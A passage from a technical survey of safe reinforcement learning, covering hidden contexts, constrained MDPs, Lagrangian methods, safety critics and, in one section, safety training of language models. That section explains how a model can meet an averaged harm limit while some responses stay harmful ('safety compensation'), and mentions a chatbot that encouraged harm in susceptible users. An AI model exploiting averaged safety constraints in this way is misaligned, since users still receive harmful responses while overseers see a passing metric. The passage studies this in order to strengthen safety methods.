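Doshi-Velez and Konidaris measured this trade-off on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They collected data for seven combinations of pole mass and length, then tested predictions on 25 combinations, with 50 new observations from each. The table gives the mean squared error for the change in the pole's angular velocity in one step, which depends on the pole's mass and length:

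| Model | Data | Error (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all poles | Earlier data, pooled | 15 |
| Separate model for each pole | 50 observations from that pole | 37 |
| Hidden-parameter model | Earlier data, with weights fitted to 50 observations | 2.5 |

With so few observations, separate models for each pole did worse than a single pooled model that ignored the differences between poles. The hidden-parameter model did best by a wide margin, though the pooled model did about as well at predicting the cart's position and the pole's angle, whose next values depend only on the current values and velocities. These are errors in predicted motion, however, and a model with a small average error can still have a large error just where the pole is about to fall.

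A hidden parameter still requires examples from across its range. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. They simulate prostate cancer therapy and describe each patient by four hidden numbers: the initial amounts of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells, how strongly the two types compete, and how fast they grow. If similar patients respond similarly to every policy, a policy trained on N simulated patients comes within a distance of the best possible average reward that shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of hidden numbers and is greater than 2. Halving this distance takes about 16 times as many patients when d = 4, and 256 times as many when d = 8.

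In simulation, policies trained on a broad artificial population worked about as well for 32 patients modelled on clinical data as policies trained on a population calibrated to those patients. The mathematical guarantee covers only new patients from the same population as the training patients. It concerns the average reward, so a policy can meet it and still do poorly for rare kinds of patient.

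### Identifying a context by experiment

In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) deal with a hidden context that takes one of a few values. They tune a controller that has to balance a Furuta pendulum, which is a pole attached to a motor-driven rotating arm. Before each run, a random number generator determines whether the pole carries one of two weights or none. The pendulum has no sensor for the weight, but a smartphone camera photographs it.

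They build on SafeOpt, an existing algorithm that tunes a controller through experiments and tries only settings that it predicts to be safe with high probability. It can handle several contexts, but only if it has the correct context as an input. Baumann and Schön supply the context as follows:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of each context from the picture, by comparing it with stored pictures whose contexts are already identified. It also calculates a margin of error, which is wide if few stored pictures resemble the new one.
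2. If the estimate minus the margin exceeds a threshold, p_safe, for some context, the algorithm accepts that context and runs the policy for it.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm runs an experiment with a policy that is safe in every context and records the trajectory, the sequence of states that the system passes through.
4. The algorithm compares the trajectory with a stored one from each known context. If one of them is close enough, the algorithm accepts its context and adds the picture to the classifier's training data.
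5. If none is close enough, the algorithm reports a new context.

The comparison in step 4 uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It relies on a similarity function k(x, y), which is largest when two measurements are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a new trajectory X and a stored trajectory Y:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

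Here x and x′ are measurements from X, and y and y′ are measurements from Y. If measurements from different trajectories are as similar as measurements from the same trajectory, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. Successive measurements of a moving pendulum are strongly correlated, so Baumann and Schön use only every fiftieth measurement.

Each run is safe with at least this probability:

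(1 − δ_safe) · p_safe · (1 − δ_class) · (1 − δ_MMD)

The three δ terms are the permitted error rates of the safe tuning algorithm, the classifier's margin and the trajectory comparison. If each is 0.05 and p_safe is 0.8, the bound is 0.69, which would allow almost a third of runs to fail. The bound is this loose because the proof counts every run in which the algorithm picks the wrong context as a failure, even if the run stays safe. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, p_safe would have to exceed 0.99, and the classifier would then rarely be confident enough to replace an experiment.

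The measured results were much better than the bound. In the physical experiments, which produced 312 pictures, the pole never dropped. Every identification by trajectory was correct. In a simulation with 1,000 rounds of tuning, SafeOpt without context information failed 55 times, while the full algorithm never failed. Identifying the context by experiment before every round also prevented all failures but took twice as long as SafeOpt alone. The classifier saved some of this extra time.

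In a further simulation with five contexts, Baumann and Schön varied the threshold p_safe from 0.5 to 0.9. Higher thresholds led to fewer wrong classifications but more experiments. Contexts that differed by much more than the measurement noise caused no errors even at 0.5. Most of the difficulty came from contexts that were close together.

The trajectory comparison is similarly limited because its guarantee applies only to contexts whose trajectories differ by a minimum amount. Halving this amount requires four times as many measurements. To guarantee that the algorithm could distinguish the unloaded pole from the pole with the first weight, Baumann and Schön would have needed about 350,000 measurements, or about half an hour of data at the simulation's rate of 200 measurements per second. They used 2,500, or 12.5 seconds of data, so the guarantee does not cover the correct identifications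 they observed for this pair.

### A policy that is safe in every context

The algorithm runs the experiment in step 3 because it doesn't know the context, so the same policy has to be safe in every context. Baumann and Schön acknowledge that this assumption may seem strong, but they argue that the policy can perform arbitrarily badly at the task itself, and that a mobile robot could satisfy the assumption by barely moving.

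For the delivery robot, slow driving is a safe common policy under the limit of 0.01 per step, but not under a limit of 1% per 20-step episode. Standing still would be safe, but the robot would learn nothing about the floor. The common policy therefore has to be safe and also produce different trajectories in different contexts. Baumann and Schön added a varying signal to the pendulum's safe controller for this purpose.

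Some systems, such as fixed-wing drones, can't stop safely. If a drone flying towards a mast in fog has to pass it on the left in one context and on the right in another, there may be no action that is safe in both. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that a single action is safe in every context, and more natural to assume that each context has a safe action. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, make this weaker assumption when they require a cost budget to hold in every context, and note that a known fallback controller usually satisfies it. In both papers, however, the agent sees the context before it acts, whereas a robot without an ice sensor can't tell when to switch to its cautious policy for icy floors.

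If the transition probabilities in every context are known, a computer can check whether any single policy is safe in all contexts. The check uses a multi-environment MDP, a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions, where the agent doesn't know which one it is in and has no prior over them. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges point out in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) that the set of possible contexts can only shrink during a run, because a context stays ruled out once the agent has ruled it out. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that must avoid harm with certainty can take only actions that are safe in every context it hasn't ruled out. The running time of the paper's check can double with each added context, but for a fixed number of contexts it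 grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

Requiring certainty is too strict for the robot. Both speeds can lead to a fall on either floor, so the check would reject every policy that moves. A slip also makes a dry floor less likely without ruling it out. Chatterjee and colleagues also give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of success a policy can guarantee in every context, but its memory requirement can grow doubly exponentially, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

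### When the context is new

Bayes' rule divides the belief among the contexts on the list, even if the true one is missing. Suppose the robot, which knows only dry and icy floors, drives fast onto spilled oil, where it slips on 5% of steps and falls on 10%. Because slips are rare, its belief moves towards a dry floor while it stays upright, although the oil is twice as dangerous as ice. A hidden-parameter model can handle a new friction value between those in its training data, but outside that range it has to extrapolate. Hallak and colleagues suggest letting their classifier reject all known models, but warn that it is much harder to evaluate how well episodes are grouped when the number of contexts is unknown.

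Baumann and Schön's algorithm adds a context to its list when a trajectory matches no stored one, but it checks for a match only if it runs an experiment. If a heavier weight looks just like a familiar one, the classifier may be confident enough that the algorithm skips the experiment and runs the wrong policy. Even when the algorithm runs the experiment, the safety guarantee depends on the common policy being safe in the new context, which the designer has to assume before anyone has encountered that context.

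## Constrained MDPs: what a budget on expected cost permits

In a constrained MDP, the cost budget has to give a robot that recognises ice a reason to slow down on it. Most methods apply the budget to cost averaged over all contexts, which can leave the robot free to drive fast on ice it can see.

### The Lagrangian method

In symbols, the problem in a constrained MDP with cost budget d is to find the policy π that solves:

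maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. In the Lagrangian method, the adjustable weight of the penalty is called the multiplier, λ, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs to estimate J_C(π).
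2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d)), where η is a step size. The multiplier rises if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under.
3. Update the policy to increase L, for instance with PPO, using the reward minus λ times the cost in place of the reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training finds the multiplier for the budget the designer sets, so nobody has to know the right size of penalty in advance, as Mestres and colleagues would have needed to with ordinary PPO.

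The delivery robot shows how the price works. Suppose it now has an ice sensor and picks one speed at the start of each 20-step episode, which keeps the arithmetic short. It earns a reward of 2 for each fast step it completes and 1 for each slow one. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the expected cost equals the probability of a fall.

| Floor | Speed | Expected return | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
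| Dry | Fast | 39.6 | 2.0% |
| Dry | Slow | 20.0 | 0.4% |
| Icy | Fast | 24.4 | 64.2% |
| Icy | Slow | 19.6 | 3.9% |

On ice, driving fast adds 4.8 to the return and 0.60 to the probability of a fall, so it is worthwhile only if the multiplier, which is the penalty for a fall, is below 4.8/0.60, or about 8. On a dry floor, driving fast adds 19.6 to the return and only 0.016 to the probability of a fall, so it is worthwhile up to a multiplier of about 1,240. At any multiplier between 8 and 1,240, the robot drives fast on dry floors and slowly on ice. A single multiplier can therefore make the robot's speed depend on the floor, provided that the budget is tight enough to push the multiplier above 8.

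Strong duality gives the method its theoretical justification. At the right multiplier, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) relies on this property and on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget. Some of the stricter constraints described below violate these conditions.

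### The budget averages over floors

The expectation in J_C covers everything that is random in an episode, including the context:

J_C(π) = Σ P(c) · J_C(π, c)

The sum runs over the contexts c, and J_C(π, c) is the expected cost in context c. Suppose the operator sets a budget of failure in 9% of episodes. If the robot drives fast everywhere, it falls in 8.2% of episodes. This is within the budget, so the multiplier stays at zero and the robot drives fast on every floor, even though it falls in 64% of icy episodes. The ice sensor makes no difference, because fast driving has the higher return on ice and the budget permits it.

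A limit of 9% in each context has a different result. It rules out the fast speed on ice but allows the slow one, with which the robot falls in 3.9% of icy episodes. The table compares the best policies that keep to one speed per floor:

| Where the 9% limit applies | Ice sensor | Speed | Falls, overall | Falls, icy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over floors | Yes or no | Fast everywhere | 8.2% | 64.2% | 38.1 |
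| Each floor | Yes | Fast on dry, slow on ice | 2.2% | 3.9% | 37.6 |
| Each floor | No | Slow everywhere | 0.75% | 3.9% | 19.9 |

With a sensor, the stricter limit reduces the robot's return by about 1% and prevents almost three quarters of its falls. An optimiser constrained only by the average budget will still choose the policy in the first row, because its return is higher (38.1 versus 37.6).

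Tightening the average budget is only a limited remedy. With a budget of 5%, the best policy chooses its speed at random when the floor is icy, driving fast with probability 47%. This uses the budget exactly and leads to a fall in 32% of icy episodes. To lower that figure to 9%, the operator would have to set the average budget at 2.7%, which they could calculate only if they knew how often ice occurs and how dangerous it is. If ice occurred in 1% of episodes instead of 10%, driving fast everywhere would lead to a fall in 2.6% of episodes, which a budget of 2.7% would allow.

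The budget also holds only for the mix of contexts used in training. If the robot that learned to drive fast everywhere moves to a building where 30% of episodes are icy, it falls in 21% of episodes, even though neither kind of floor has changed.

### Averaging over training

Lagrangian training also averages over training rounds. With the 5% budget and a step size of 100, the robot's multiplier starts at 0 and climbs to 3.2, 6.4 and 9.6. When the multiplier is above 8, the robot slows down on ice and its fall rate drops to 2.2%, so the multiplier falls to 6.8. The robot then speeds up again, the multiplier rises to 10.0, and the cycle continues indefinitely. Averaged over many rounds, the robot falls in 5% of episodes, but in each round its policy is either well over the budget or well under it.

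Müller and colleagues explain that the standard guarantees for such methods add up violations over training, so an unsafe episode can be cancelled out by one that was safer than necessary. A method that alternates between the two can have a total violation of zero while being unsafe every second episode. They point out that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for having crashed a vehicle into a wall. They therefore count only the positive part of each violation. They prove that this stricter total still grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the algorithm adds to L a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that keeps the multiplier small. These terms damp the cycle, so that the current policy, and not just the average of all past policies, approaches the optimum.

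The standard update reacts only to accumulated error, which control engineers would recognise as the cause of the cycle. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known remedy by Stooke and colleagues, who added a term for the present excess cost to damp the swings and a term for its trend to anticipate violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Its formula includes the standard update and the one by Stooke and colleagues as special cases, and the controller reduced the oscillation in simulations.

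These improvements help the agent hit its budget accurately, but they do not change what the budget covers. Even the stricter count of Müller and colleagues uses each policy's expected cost, which for the robot is still an average over dry and icy floors. With a 9% budget, a perfectly steady controller would therefore still drive fast on ice.

### Language models: the prompt as context

The same problem occurs when developers train language models to be both helpful and harmless. The context is the user's prompt, the action is the model's response, and the cost measures how harmful the response is. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Lagrangian method to this field. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Dai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately,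 then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model is meant to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

They began with the constraint that a safety engineer would want, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning methods cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the mean cost over all prompts and responses:

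E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and C is the cost model's score. The number d is a safety margin, so a larger d makes the limit stricter. One multiplier then sets the trade-off between helpfulness and harm for all prompts.

The behavior this limit permits depends on the training prompts, because a larger share of easy prompts lowers the mean cost without making any response safer. Before each of their three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of ordinary prompts, safety-related prompts that the model already handled well, safety-related prompts that it did not handle well, and new attacks written by testers.

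*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "safety compensation". In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model satisfies the limit although the second response is harmful. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, which encouraged harmful behaviour only in a susceptible 2% of users, could satisfy the limit in the same way. If its responses had a cost of +10 for those users and −1 for everyone else, the mean would be −0.78.

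Compensation is easier here than for the robot because costs can be negative. The robot's cost is never below zero, so a dry floor can contribute only the part of the budget that it leaves unused. A very harmless response to one prompt can have a negative cost, which raises the total cost allowed for all the other prompts.

#### Penalising only the harmful responses

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to set negative costs to zero before averaging. Their method, rectified policy optimization, maximises:

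E[R(x, y) − λ · max(0, C(x, y))]

R is the reward model's score, and another term keeps the model close to its starting point. For costs of −10 and +5, the average of max(0, C) is 2.5, because the −10 counts as 0 and the harmful response's +5 counts in full. In each training batch, the algorithm trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and on unsafe ones for a weighted combination of helpfulness and lower cost. After each batch, λ, the weight on cost, grows in proportion to the average of max(0, C), up to a maximum. It never falls, so safe responses cannot reduce the penalty on unsafe ones.

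This λ is not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. An average of max(0, C) cannot be negative, so no policy can get strictly below the limit of zero, and Slater's condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore expect strong duality to fail too and do not rely on it.

They compared the method with Safe RLHF on two small open models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The table gives the mean cost, the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe, the share that GPT-4 judged safe on a different mix of test prompts, and the change in the mean helpfulness score:

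| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

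On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF kept the mean cost well below its limit of zero, yet almost a quarter of the responses were unsafe. The rectified method reduced this share to less than a tenth. Part of the improvement may reflect a stronger penalty, since the mean cost also fell a lot, and Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have achieved some of it. The Alpaca-7B results are better evidence of compensation because the mean costs are close, but 9.4% of responses are unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with the rectified method.

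The first safety column probably overstates every method's safety, because the same cost model was used for both training and evaluation. GPT-4 also ranked the rectified method well ahead, but judged 28% to 31% of that method's responses unsafe. The method made harmful responses much rarer but did not come close to guaranteeing a safe response to every prompt.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the limit on the mean did not make the model any safer, but training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

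The remedy does not carry over directly to the robot. A fall costs 1 and a safe episode costs 0, so setting negative costs to zero changes nothing. The penalty would have to apply to the amount by which the fall probability in each context exceeds the limit:

Σ P(c) · max(0, J_C(π, c) − 0.09)

To estimate this, the designer needs several episodes labelled as coming from the same context. A language model's trainer is better off, because the cost model gives every response a graded score.

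That makes the method depend heavily on the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticises the cost model used in Safe RLHF, which learns largely from comparisons. When both responses are harmless, it still has to rank one as worse, and this can push a harmless response's cost above zero. It also reacts to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, the cost model scored a response that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting as unsafe. Such errors can partly cancel out in a mean over many prompts, but not under a rectified penalty, which pushes the language model away from every harmless response that the cost model wrongly flags.

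#### Newer methods that still average

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 improve on Safe RLHF in other respects but keep the average over prompts. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues themselves use a fixed penalty on max(0, E[C] − d), where d is a threshold for the mean cost. Unlike the formula of Peng and colleagues, theirs averages costs before setting negative values to zero, so costs of −10 and +5 again incur no penalty when d is zero. The fixed penalty removes the need to adjust a multiplier, and they prove that the violation of the mean limit shrinks as the penalty's weight grows. They state that the constraint holds in expectation and not for each response, arguing that a limit on the worst response would make training brittle.

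In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) guard against a model meeting its cost limit on the training data by luck. They set some prompts aside, calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost of the trained model's responses to them, and release the model only if the bound is low enough. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". This is an improvement for an operator who has to certify a model, but the test still certifies only the mean. Suppose half of 1,000 test responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of +5. The mean is −2.5 with a standard deviation of 7.5, so the 95% upper bound is about −2.1. The model passes a limit of zero even though half its responses exceed that limit. More test data with the same split would lower the bound further, so the model would still pass.

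Other developers leave the weights unchanged and apply the constraint when the model responds. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generate several responses to each prompt and select the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They set λ with a quick search on a small set of prompts, so that the mean cost just meets the limit. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, this method was the best of those that need no retraining, but Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best overall.

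Their value of λ for that model was 0.6, and it applies to every prompt. Suppose a harmful candidate response has a reward of 5 and a cost of 5, and a harmless one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The harmful response scores 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 and the harmless one scores 0.6, so the method selects the harmful one. The mean cost stays within the limit because lower costs on other prompts offset this one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set.

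A further method from 2026 constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only its mean, so that rare but severe failures count for more. This is a stronger requirement when costs are graded. The robot's cost is either 0 or 1, so the mean already determines the whole distribution, and constraining a distribution that covered all floors together would not help. The safety experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the simpler constraint on the mean, estimating expected cost from a batch of prompts and comparing it with a single threshold.

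### Stricter constraints and their price

#### A limit in every context

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) requires the expected cost to stay within the limit in every context. The setting is a contextual bandit, in which the agent observes a context, makes one decision and sees the outcome. In the paper's example, a clinical trial that assigns doses, a limit on the average risk could let a low risk for one patient offset a high risk for another. The paper's constraint instead requires an acceptable risk for each patient, given that patient's characteristics.

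The algorithm keeps all cost functions consistent with the data so far. For each possible decision, it calculates the highest expected cost that any of these functions assigns, and it chooses only among decisions for which this cost is within the limit. A kind of patient that is rare in the data therefore gets cautious treatment until there is more evidence.

How much reward the agent loses depends mainly on whether it can observe the context. A limit on each floor reduces the robot's return by about 1% with an ice sensor and by nearly half without one. Hu and colleagues assume that the agent observes the context before it acts.

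A designer can also try to learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty for harm is larger where harm is likely. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to produce these multipliers, and explains why earlier attempts oscillated even more than a single multiplier does. One reason is that a network generalises, so a high multiplier near a hazard also raises the multipliers of nearby safe states and makes the agent too cautious there. The paper adds a term that responds to violations immediately, before the multiplier adjusts.

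#### A limit at every step

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected cost of each action, so a cautious step later cannot offset a dangerous one. An action is permitted only if its expected cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to has a permitted action. This excludes actions that are harmless in themselves but could lead to a state with no safe action.

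Step-wise limits can be stricter than necessary. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time as long as it doesn't drain its battery. Similarly, to keep the robot from falling in more than 9% of 20-step episodes on any floor, a single limit on the probability of a fall at each step would have to be 0.0047. This limit forbids even one fast step on ice, although one fast step and 19 slow ones would lead to a fall in only 8.5% of icy episodes.

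A step-wise limit also doesn't prevent averaging over a context missing from the state. Under the operator's limit of 0.01 per step, a robot without an ice sensor may start fast on every floor, because the constraint stops it from offsetting one step against another but not from offsetting icy floors against dry ones.

#### A limit on the cost that actually occurs

An expected cost is an average even when the context is fixed, because the same dose affects two similar patients differently. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the realised cost, meaning the cost that actually occurs. It has to stay at or below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ in every round. In their model, a higher dose increases both the average toxicity and its variability. A dose is safe if:

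g · (m + κ · √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

Here g, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the dose's effect, m is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose, and κ describes how variable the toxicity is. In an invented example, m = 0.5, κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.6. A limit on expected cost permits the full dose, since 0.5 is less than 0.6. But if toxicity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, 31% of such patients would exceed the threshold. With δ = 0.05, the formula limits g to at most 0.61.

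Some of this reduction comes from not knowing the shape of the distribution. If the doctor knew it was a bell curve, g could be as high as 0.72. Because the formula must also cover less favourable distributions, the patient receives a weaker treatment.

For harms that either happen or don't, a limit on realised cost adds nothing. If a fall has cost 1 and the threshold is below 1, keeping the cost under the threshold with probability at least 0.91 is the same as keeping the probability of a fall at or below 9%.

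#### A limit for every transition model in a set

If the agent cannot see the context, the designer can require the policy to meet the budget under every transition model that might apply. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) does this for agents that train in a simulator and then move to an environment with different physics. It proves that if the possible models differ by a bounded amount, some degree of robustness in the simulator guarantees safety in all of them. The proof does not show that a policy this robust exists. For example, a robot without an ice sensor can meet a limit of 9% on both floors by driving slowly, but no policy that moves the robot meets a limit of 1%.

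An agent can often satisfy such a constraint by standing still, and a cautious one may learn to do so. Zubia and colleagues therefore reward their agent for the distance it moves. To imitate the effects of unfamiliar physics, they also disturb its actions during training, at random or with a second agent that tries to cause harm.

They then tested each agent with 64 combinations of mass and friction, from half to one and a half times their normal values. The simplest environment had one hazard and a cost budget of 5. An agent trained without disturbances had an average cost of 317 over the 64 combinations and 805 in the worst one. An agent trained with random disturbances at one setting had an average cost of 0.1 and a worst case of 3.2, so it stayed within the budget for every combination. When a second agent caused the disturbances during training, at the same setting, the average cost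 was 2.7, which is within the budget, but the worst case was 38.5, almost eight times the budget.

The gains did not extend reliably to harder environments. With five moving hazards and a budget of 8, the successful setting reduced the worst cost from 863 to 96, still far above the budget. With eight hazards and eight other obstacles, it raised the worst cost from 537 to 859. Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of agents and caution against drawing conclusions about which strength of disturbance is best.

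Robust constraints can also undermine the Lagrangian method. In an ordinary constrained MDP, tossing a coin between two policies averages both their rewards and their costs, and there is always a single policy with the same averages. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that this no longer holds if the worst transition model differs between policies. Strong duality can then fail, and adjusting a multiplier may never lead to the best safe policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves that this happens in an example with only two states and one uncertain probability, and proposes a method that does not need strong duality. However, *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) treats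 a version of the robust problem in which strong duality holds.

### Why learning needs a safe start

All of these constraints are difficult to satisfy during learning, because an agent that knows nothing about costs has to begin with some action, and that action may be unsafe.

No algorithm can avoid this. When the drone approaches a mast in fog, the safe side is the right in one context and the left in the other, and the drone can't tell which context it is in. If it goes right with probability q on its first flight, it crashes with probability 1 − q in the first context and q in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a crash probability below 50% in both contexts on that flight.

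Zuo and colleagues accept this and assume only that a safe policy exists, not that the agent knows it. Their algorithm may violate the constraint while it learns, but the total violation grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 multiplies that bound by ten and divides the average per episode by ten. This guarantee is useful in a simulator or where violations are minor, but of little use if the first violation destroys the drone.

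Kitamura and colleagues satisfy the constraint from the first episode by giving the agent a policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit by some margin. The agent uses this policy until it has enough data about the policy, then switches to another only if a pessimistic estimate of the other policy's cost is within the limit. The number of times it has to fall back on the known policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training.

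A larger margin allows more exploration. Suppose a robot on ice must keep its overall probability of a fall to at most 9% per episode, and knows that driving slowly leads to a fall in 3.9% of episodes. It wants to try a new way of driving that might always end in a fall. It can do so in about one episode in 19 and stay within the limit. If the known policy led to a fall in 8.5% of episodes, the robot could experiment only once in about 180 episodes. Kitamura and colleagues' bound on the reward lost during learning grows as the margin shrinks, and it is an open question whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

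As the example shows, "zero violation" in this literature means that each policy's expected cost, averaged over the coin toss that decides whether to experiment, stays within the limit. The robot may well fall in the episodes where it does experiment.

A safe start can be built into the problem or assumed. In the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, it is built in, because a dose of zero has no toxicity. Known bounds on toxicity then show that small positive doses are also safe, and the algorithm can learn from those. Hu and colleagues assume a conservative treatment with a known risk that is the same for every patient. Slow driving doesn't quite meet this assumption, because its risk is ten times higher on ice than on a dry floor, but standing still does.

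Zubia and colleagues train an agent in the simulator, where violations do no harm, and then use it as a guide for a second agent, which learns the actual task in the new environment. As soon as the second agent incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. In the environment with five hazards, with 1.5 times the normal mass and half the normal friction, a guide trained with disturbances kept the second agent almost entirely within its budget from the start of training. In the simplest environment, however, the guide that had stayed within budget for all 64 combinations of mass and friction protected the second agent very poorly under the worst of them. A policy that is safe when it acts alone may be unable to recover from situations that another agent has led it into.

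## Risk models learned from data

In the experiments of Zubia and colleagues, the guide takes over only once the second agent has incurred a cost. To switch earlier, an agent has to predict harm. It can learn to do this from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities, but its predictions depend on the mix of contexts in its data.

### How a safety critic learns

A safety critic is a risk model that learns by bootstrapping, which means that it uses its own later predictions as training targets. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic Q to satisfy this equation:

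Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy chooses in s′. Like the formula for hₙ, the equation works backwards from harm, but it uses a discount γ instead of a fixed number of steps.

For a robot that always drives fast and falls with probability p per step, the solution is γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.95, this gives 0.49 on ice and 0.019 on a dry floor. Without the discount, the solution would be 1 on both floors, because the robot would eventually fall if it drove forever.

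The critic is a neural network. For each recorded transition, the training algorithm calculates the right-hand side of the equation, using a delayed copy of the network for Q(s′, a′). It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. The algorithm uses the recorded next states in place of the transition probabilities. A fall first raises the estimate for the step just before it, and repeated updates then raise the estimates for earlier steps.

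The training data must include failures. Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail in a practice environment, such as a simulator, and then use the critic to protect the agent while it learns a new task. The risk estimates also depend on the policy that collected the data. If the data includes reckless behaviour from early in training, cautious actions look dangerous because reckless ones followed them. On ice, for example, one slow step followed by 19 fast ones leads to a fall 62% of the time, whereas 20 slow steps do so only 3.9% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this problem by training the critic on episodes in which it already restricts the agent's actions.

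### What the agent does with the prediction

The simplest use of a critic is as a filter. Srinivasan and colleagues give zero probability to any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and the policy chooses among the rest. While the agent learns the new task, they also add a Lagrangian penalty on the estimated risk.

A filter helps little if the policy has no good action to propose. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a second policy, the recovery policy, only to lower the estimated risk. The task policy is trained to maximise reward and proposes an action at each step. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy then learns from the outcome as if its own proposal had caused it, so it stops proposing actions that trigger a recovery. Without this relabelling, the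 agent rarely completed its task.

The Recovery RL paper compares its method with several others that used its critic as a penalty, one of which also filtered actions. It scores each method by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times higher on a surgical robot that had to move past obstacles using camera images. Because the score is a ratio, a method with many violations can still score well if it also has many successes.

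The critic and the recovery policy learned from recorded violations before the agent started. In a task where a robot arm lifts one block from among others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, although the main experiment used 20,000. When violations occurred, the recovery policy was usually already in control. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not prevent the violation.

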